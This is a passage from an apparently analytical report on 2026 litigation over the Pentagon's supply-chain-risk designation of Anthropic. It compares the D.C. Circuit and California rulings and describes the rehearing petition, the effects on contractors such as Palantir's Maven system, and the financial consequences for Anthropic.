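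She was most concerned about the ruling's effect on other companies. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce limits the Department dislikes poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating" its product. She wrote that the company that replaces Anthropic will face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress had intended the Act to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how a customer uses a product.

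The majority's answer has to be that the Secretary cannot designate a company merely for being difficult. He must also find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and a court can review that finding. How well this protects a contractor depends on how closely judges review the finding, and in this case the majority deferred considerably to the Secretary.

### Both readings applied to an ordinary software license

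Suppose the Army buys a mapping program licensed for 500 users. The Army knows when it signs that the program will not open for a 501st.

Under the majority's definitions, the vendor is a supply chain risk because it controls the program's design in order to decline to allow a use. The Secretary still could not reasonably exclude the vendor, because the Army can buy more licenses, which is obviously less intrusive. Under Henderson's reading, the vendor is not a supply chain risk because it stated its limit openly and so deceived no one, and the question of less intrusive measures does not arise.

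Now suppose the license forbids using the program to aim missiles, and the program rejects coordinates from a weapon system. This is close to Anthropic's situation. Under the majority's reading, the Secretary could plausibly say the limit endangers operations and exclude the vendor from the whole Department, including from other companies' products. Under Henderson's reading, he could decline to buy the program, or he could require prime contractors to supply one without the limit, but he could not use section 4713.

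If the license contained the same ban but nothing in the program enforced it, Henderson's answer would be the same, while the majority's is unclear. Katsas emphasized limits that Anthropic had built into its product, and a vendor that can only sue for breach of contract does not control how the program runs. Such a vendor could still refuse to deliver the next version, though, and Henderson evidently believed that the majority's reasoning would cover that vendor too.

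Both readings cover a vendor that secretly programs its software to fail when it detects a missile launcher, and a vendor that discloses some limits but hides others.

Henderson's reading gives more natural results in the first two cases, because a buyer can protect itself against a limit it has read in the contract but needs a special power to deal with one it cannot see. Her reading works less well if a vendor openly reserves the right to switch off its software whenever it likes. That right would be very dangerous for an army, but because the vendor had disclosed it, the Department would have to remove the product through ordinary contract changes, one prime contractor at a time.

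### Where the two courts agree and where they conflict

Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. He held that her decision did not control a case under a different statute. The two courts gave opposite answers to several other questions that were nearly the same in both cases.

| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit, section 4713 | Can both be right? |
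|---|---|---|---|
| Do Anthropic's open limits on Claude amount to a supply chain risk? | No | Yes | Yes, because the definitions differ |
| Did Hegseth properly reject less intrusive measures? | No | Yes | Doubtful, because both statutes require the same finding |
| Did the missing procedural steps matter? | Yes | No | Possibly, because the steps and the rules on harmless error differ |
| Did the Department violate due process? | Yes | No | Doubtful, because the courts disagreed about the need for speed |
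| Did Anthropic's speech help cause the designation? | Yes | No | Hardly |

There is real agreement on the first question. An American company that openly limits its product may fall under a law about any person who "manipulates" a system but not under one about adversaries who "subvert" it. Congress can write both a narrow power and a broad one, even if it is strange that the broad one covers email software and the narrow one covers weapons.

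Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day, after the announcement on X, and Michael's memorandum supported both. It is hard to imagine that he wanted to punish Anthropic's speech with one determination but not the other, so the conflict over cause is not about statutory wording.

Part of the difference comes from what each judge counted as speech. Katsas asked whether the Department had punished Anthropic for its general advocacy. Lin also counted the company's explanations of its limits and its public account of the dispute, which were much closer in time to the designation. The judges also asked different questions about proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public, while Katsas held that Anthropic had not shown that speech was a cause.

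One of the two courts is probably wrong about why Hegseth acted, even though they were judging different penalties. Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which went far beyond anything a contract dispute required and are easier to explain as punishment. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, which is closer to what an unhappy customer might do. But Lin found retaliation in the section 3252 designation too, so the difference in penalties doesn't reconcile the rulings.

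Congress could settle the disagreement over the definition by changing a few words, but not the disagreement over motive. If it replaced "any person" with "adversary" in section 4713, or added "covertly" before "manipulate", neither statute would probably cover an open restriction like Anthropic's. Congress could instead endorse the majority's view by listing a supplier's limits on lawful military use as a risk.

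### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes the petition's four arguments.

Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of the statute gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also objects that Hegseth claimed urgency in a "single conclusory sentence" and that the majority wrongly excused the missing notice as harmless.

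On due process, Anthropic argues that the court ignored its own precedent. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department had to notify certain groups before labeling them foreign terrorist organizations, unless it could show a particular need not to. Anthropic says that an American company now gets "less procedural protection" than such groups. The comparison is effective but inexact, because a terrorist designation freezes a group's assets and makes supporting it a crime, which is much worse than losing even a very large customer. But heavier consequences usually come with a greater need for surprise, and the Department had little need for surprise here because it had already threatened Anthropic in person.

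Fourth, Anthropic argues that the designation was retaliatory. The company quotes Hegseth's attacks on its "rhetoric" and "ideology" and cites Lin's finding of "direct evidence" that its speech motivated the parallel designation.

The full court usually rehears a case only to settle a conflict with earlier decisions or to decide a question "of exceptional importance". Anthropic claims both. The decision's conflict with Lin's ruling carries limited weight, since a trial judge in another part of the country does not bind the D.C. Circuit. The claim of importance is more promising, because this was apparently the first case on section 4713 and the majority's definition applies to every agency and almost every supplier of information technology. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the decision exposes American firms to punishment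 for refusing Pentagon demands.

Bot Mutiny found no government response filed by October 14, and a Pentagon spokesperson told CNBC that the Department does not comment on litigation. The lack of a response at that stage means little, because the federal appeals rules let the winning side respond to such a petition only if the court asks. The judges ordinarily ask before granting one, so an order telling the government to respond would be an early sign of interest.

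Morse based the forecast of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the full D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive branch. Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule its panels in disputes over presidential power, but not how often it has left similar rulings alone, and it rehears very few cases of any kind. Henderson's dissent improves Anthropic's chances somewhat, because it gives the other judges a complete alternative reading of the statute that would let them rule for the company without deciding Hegseth's motives.

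The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. If the court grants it, the designation will stay in force during the rehearing unless the judges suspend it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that the California and Washington rulings could both face years of appeals. A Ninth Circuit decision in Anthropic's favor would make Supreme Court review more likely, because two appeals courts would then disagree about whether the government punished the company for its speech.

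## What the designation required of Palantir and other contractors

Palantir had already removed Claude from its best-known military product by the time the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation in September. The Department had addressed its designation letters only to Anthropic, so the exclusion applied to Palantir and other contractors through their own contracts. Each contractor's obligations depended on which designation was in force, what it sold to the Department, and where it used Claude.

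### How the exclusion moves down a supply chain

The March order that gave the Department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products also required contracting officers, who sign and manage contracts, to write the restriction into current and future contracts. A company bidding for a new contract can leave Claude out of its offer. Changing an existing contract is harder because both sides have already agreed to its terms. If removing Claude makes the work slower or more expensive, the contractor can usually ask for more time or money.

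The Department contracts only with the prime contractor. The prime contractor has to put the restriction into its subcontracts, and its subcontractors have to do the same with theirs, which procurement lawyers call a flow-down. Suppose a prime contractor builds an intelligence system for the Navy and hires an analytics firm. That firm licenses a translation tool from a startup, and the tool sends the text to Claude. The prime contractor may never have heard of the startup, but it is responsible to the Navy for the whole system. To comply, it has to ask the analytics firm what is in its product, and the analytics firm has to ask the startup.

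According to the case summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket, the Department also prohibited contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. That rule is simple to apply when a contractor buys directly from Anthropic, but many companies get Claude through a cloud provider without a contract with Anthropic. The government limited the section 3252 designation to formal subcontracts but read section 4713 as barring any use of Anthropic's products in work on Department contracts, regardless of who sold them.

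Some uses of Claude are also hard to find. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that contractors supply some products that include Claude and others "created using Anthropic's technology to various degrees". A company can check whether its software sends requests to Claude much more easily than it can learn which model a subcontractor's programmer used to write a piece of code last year.

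Such gaps in knowledge are dangerous for a contractor that must sign a certification of compliance. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times what the government lost. In February, a senior official threatened to make all the Department's vendors certify that they used no Anthropic models. The Department can reasonably ask a contractor to certify that a product it delivers does not contain Claude, because the Department is buying that product. Requiring a certification about the contractor's whole business would bring back Hegseth's ban on commercial activity in another form, which neither statute authorizes.

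### What was in force from February to December 2026

| Dates | Trump's order to agencies | Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Section 3252 designation | Section 4713 designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 to March 2 | In force | Announced | Not yet issued | Not yet issued |
| March 3 to April 1 | In force | Still posted, but government lawyers conceded on March 24 that it had no legal effect | In force | In force |
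| April 2 to August 26 | Blocked | Blocked | Suspended | In force; court refused a stay on April 8 |
| August 27 to September 24 | Ruled unlawful | Ruled unlawful | Struck down | In force |
| From September 25 | Ruled unlawful | Ruled unlawful | Struck down | Upheld; rehearing request pending |

Morse reported the rehearing request as still pending on November 20.

The section 4713 designation has been in force continuously since March. Judge Lin's rulings therefore helped Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and private companies much more than its business with defense contractors. In April, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products and, according to the law firm Wiley, allowed agencies to connect their systems to them. A software company could then sell a product containing Claude to the Department of Agriculture but not to the Army.

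Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk memorandum, called the Washington case "the more important one" at a conference in September. He was right about contractors, because although the California case decided whether they could keep dealing with Anthropic at all, only a ruling in Washington against the section 4713 designation could have let them put Claude back into the Department's systems.

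### Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with software for analyzing drone footage. The system combines large amounts of classified data and helps military staff find targets and decide which to strike first. Claude was one component, and language models are usually a small part of Palantir's applications, so Claude may seem easy to replace.

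Replacing a model is difficult largely because of what developers have built around it. They write instructions that suit that model and connect its answers to other programs, and users learn what mistakes to expect. A competing model might put the same information in a different order, which could cause errors in the next program, or leave out a detail that an analyst relies on. Engineers have to test each connection again on a classified network that few of them are allowed to access.

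The Department had to start this work during the war with Iran, in which US forces had used Claude since the first strikes on February 28. McNamee, writing for the Australian business news site Capital Brief, cites Washington Post sources who said that Maven, which included Claude, was providing targets and target priorities in real time. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* reports that Pentagon officials described more ordinary uses to CBS News, saying Claude summarized long documents for analysts, organized logistics data and helped find gaps in military supply chains.

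Both accounts may be accurate, since a summary of intelligence reports can help an officer choose a target. Neither suggests that Claude chose and attacked targets without a person, which Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons forbids. In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. He added that using Claude there would not have violated the two restrictions. His answer fits Anthropic's argument in court that it cannot see how the military uses a deployed model, and it also shows how much military use the company was willing to allow.

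In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Department was pursuing several language models. Forces that did not yet depend on Claude could act sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps technology program Project Dynamis, said on March 20 that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, citing recent guidance from the Department, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. His remark suggests that Palantir could already supply Maven without Claude, or expected to soon.

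Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Together with Stanley's estimate, this suggests that Palantir switched between late April and July.

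The 180 days ended in early September, so by Michael's figures the Department missed its deadline. BBC News reported on October 5 that the Department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. If that is correct, Claude remained in some of the Department's systems for roughly seven months after Hegseth signed the designations.

Michael said the change had "been great". He said Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. That may be true, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had a reason to present the replacement as a success. Users may also have been comparing new versions of ChatGPT with an older version of Claude.

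Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on the Department's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email.

Michael gave a more convincing reason for the change when he said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it. A system that can switch between several models is safer if one supplier falls behind its competitors, goes out of business or raises its prices. The Department could have required such a system in its contracts with Palantir without designating Anthropic, although it would still have needed time to prepare the other models for classified work.

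Section 4713 required Palantir to remove Claude from Maven, but neither designation required it to remove Claude from its products for hospitals or banks.

### What other companies did

Microsoft kept Claude available to its customers through Microsoft 365, the programming platform GitHub and its AI Foundry service, except for work under Department contracts. This followed the law closely, because buying from Microsoft gives the Department no authority over what Microsoft offers to other customers, such as an accounting firm.

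The same rule applied to Amazon and Google, which had more at stake because they also rent computers to Anthropic. Neither designation required them to end those rentals, because the rentals do not put Claude into a Department system. But Amazon could not keep supplying Claude to military users through its classified cloud once the Department had told its staff to remove Claude from every system.

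Small defense companies went further in the first days. McNamee reports, citing CNBC, that ten startups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defense work. They did so partly out of legal duty and partly out of caution. The designations covered Claude where it was part of what a startup sold to the Department, but did not clearly cover a startup's use of Claude to draft a proposal or test its own code, especially under section 3252.

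But a startup whose only large customer is the military has little to gain from defending that distinction. It can replace a drafting tool in a week, but it might lose the contract in a dispute with a contracting officer. A large arms maker has more lawyers and can better afford to keep two sets of tools. It also has far more subcontractors to check, so a total ban on Claude may be easier for it to enforce than one with exceptions.

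Inaccurate descriptions of the label gave companies another reason to be careful. In October, long after government lawyers had disavowed the ban on commercial activity, Vincent wrote in the trade publication DefenseScoop that the label "functionally bars" defense contractors from doing commercial business with Anthropic. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) more accurately described an exclusion from military contracts. A contracts manager who read only the first description might have canceled all of the company's Claude subscriptions.

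### Continued use in other parts of the government

The phase-out worked as a general exemption for the Department itself. Its staff could keep using Claude while they looked for a replacement, and the companies that supplied Claude to them could continue to supply it.

Some reports also describe new use, such as the National Security Agency's deployment of Anthropic's Mythos model. In her August ruling, Lin wrote that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". If the agency was only trying out the model without buying it, it could argue that a procurement law did not apply. But it would still have needed an exception to the Department's March order, which covered all systems and networks.

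Contractors had to follow the Pentagon's position on Anthropic in their defense work, even though the civilian side of the government was friendlier to the company. On September 3, a week after Lin's ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. A top Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist in response to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

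Lin took the interest in Mythos as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage, but it is weaker evidence against the argument that the D.C. Circuit accepted. An agency that uses an AI model to look for software flaws may not mind a restriction that would be unacceptable in a weapon system, so the government could sensibly buy from Anthropic for one purpose and not the other. But Hegseth's section 4713 determination applied to all of Anthropic's covered products throughout the Department, regardless of purpose.

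### The financial effect on Anthropic

In March, Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. The agreement that the Department canceled was worth at most $200 million over two years, so most of the loss would have to come from other customers, including contractors that dropped Claude, civilian agencies that obeyed Trump's order and private companies that became nervous.

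The court orders quickly reduced that danger. Lin's injunction took effect less than five weeks after the two posts, and most civilian agencies continued to work with Anthropic. The highest estimates probably did not come true, because they assumed that customers would read the government's actions broadly and that the actions would stay in force. But the loss of defense work continued because the section 4713 designation remained in effect.

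Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, as the government pointed out in court. This growth shows that the label did not cripple the company while the injunction was in force, though revenue might have grown faster without the label. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly gave up a planned investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute.

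Anthropic described the harm from the designation differently to its customers and to the courts. On March 5, its chief executive told customers in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Four days later, the company went to court and warned that its losses might reach billions. Both statements could be true if a few customers accounted for much of the revenue at risk, or if unaffected customers left out of fear. But neither is a neutral estimate, because Anthropic wanted to keep its customers calm and needed to show the judges serious harm.

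On October 2, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering warned investors of lost revenue, business disruption and harm to the company's reputation. Anthropic made the prospectus public on October 26. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the prospectus warns that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

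The warning about contract terms describes a plausible lasting harm, although companies tend to include anything that might go wrong in such warnings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. A defense contractor that wants to use Claude in its commercial business might ask for the right to cancel without penalty if the government extends the exclusion. Anthropic would then bear some of the designation's risk even when it won the sale.

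### Advice to contractors after September 25

After the appeals court's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. They did not present this as a legal requirement. The ruling concerned the Department's own supply chain and did not revive the ban on commercial activity.

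The advice makes sense mainly because the reach of section 4713 is uncertain. The government conceded that programmers may use Claude to write military software, but that concession concerned the designation under section 3252, which no longer exists. A contractor that relied on the same argument under section 4713 would be taking a risk, because no court has clearly settled the question.

A company with separate defense and commercial divisions could keep Claude in the commercial one. It would need separate accounts, limits on who can use them, and records that let an auditor check where the model was used. A firm whose ten engineers all work for both the Army and a retailer would find that separation hard to maintain. Switching to another model may be cheaper for that firm, even though the law does not require it for the retailer's work. Either company would still have to ask its subcontractors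 about the products they supply to the Department.

The technology trade association CCIA called the ruling troubling and warned that it increased contractors' uncertainty. Before the ruling, a supplier could reasonably assume that it might lose a sale over a restriction stated openly in its license. Now the Department might also exclude the supplier from other companies' products over the same restriction. Suppliers cannot reliably predict which restrictions the Department will tolerate, because the majority left much of that judgment to the Secretary.

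The designation may work against the Department's plan to use several models. Some AI companies will accept its terms to win the business, as OpenAI, Google and xAI have been willing to do at least in part. Others may decide that a military contract is not worth the risk to their business with other customers and never bid. The Department would then have fewer suppliers and could not negotiate with companies whose restrictions it might have accepted. Officials could answer that a supplier unwilling to accept lawful military use is no real alternative in a war. That is a fair answer for weapons and operational planning, but less so for payroll or translation.

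Seventeen former national security officials raised the same concern on October 20 in a brief supporting a rehearing. They included Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. The officials wrote that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" and set the rules nationwide, because Congress sends every challenge under section 4713 to the D.C. Circuit. They are right about the nationwide effect, but "all" is probably too broad. A company that sells boots or artillery shells has no control over them after delivery. The ruling matters most to companies that sell software, cloud services and AI models, because they decide what the next version will do and customers cannot easily do without it.
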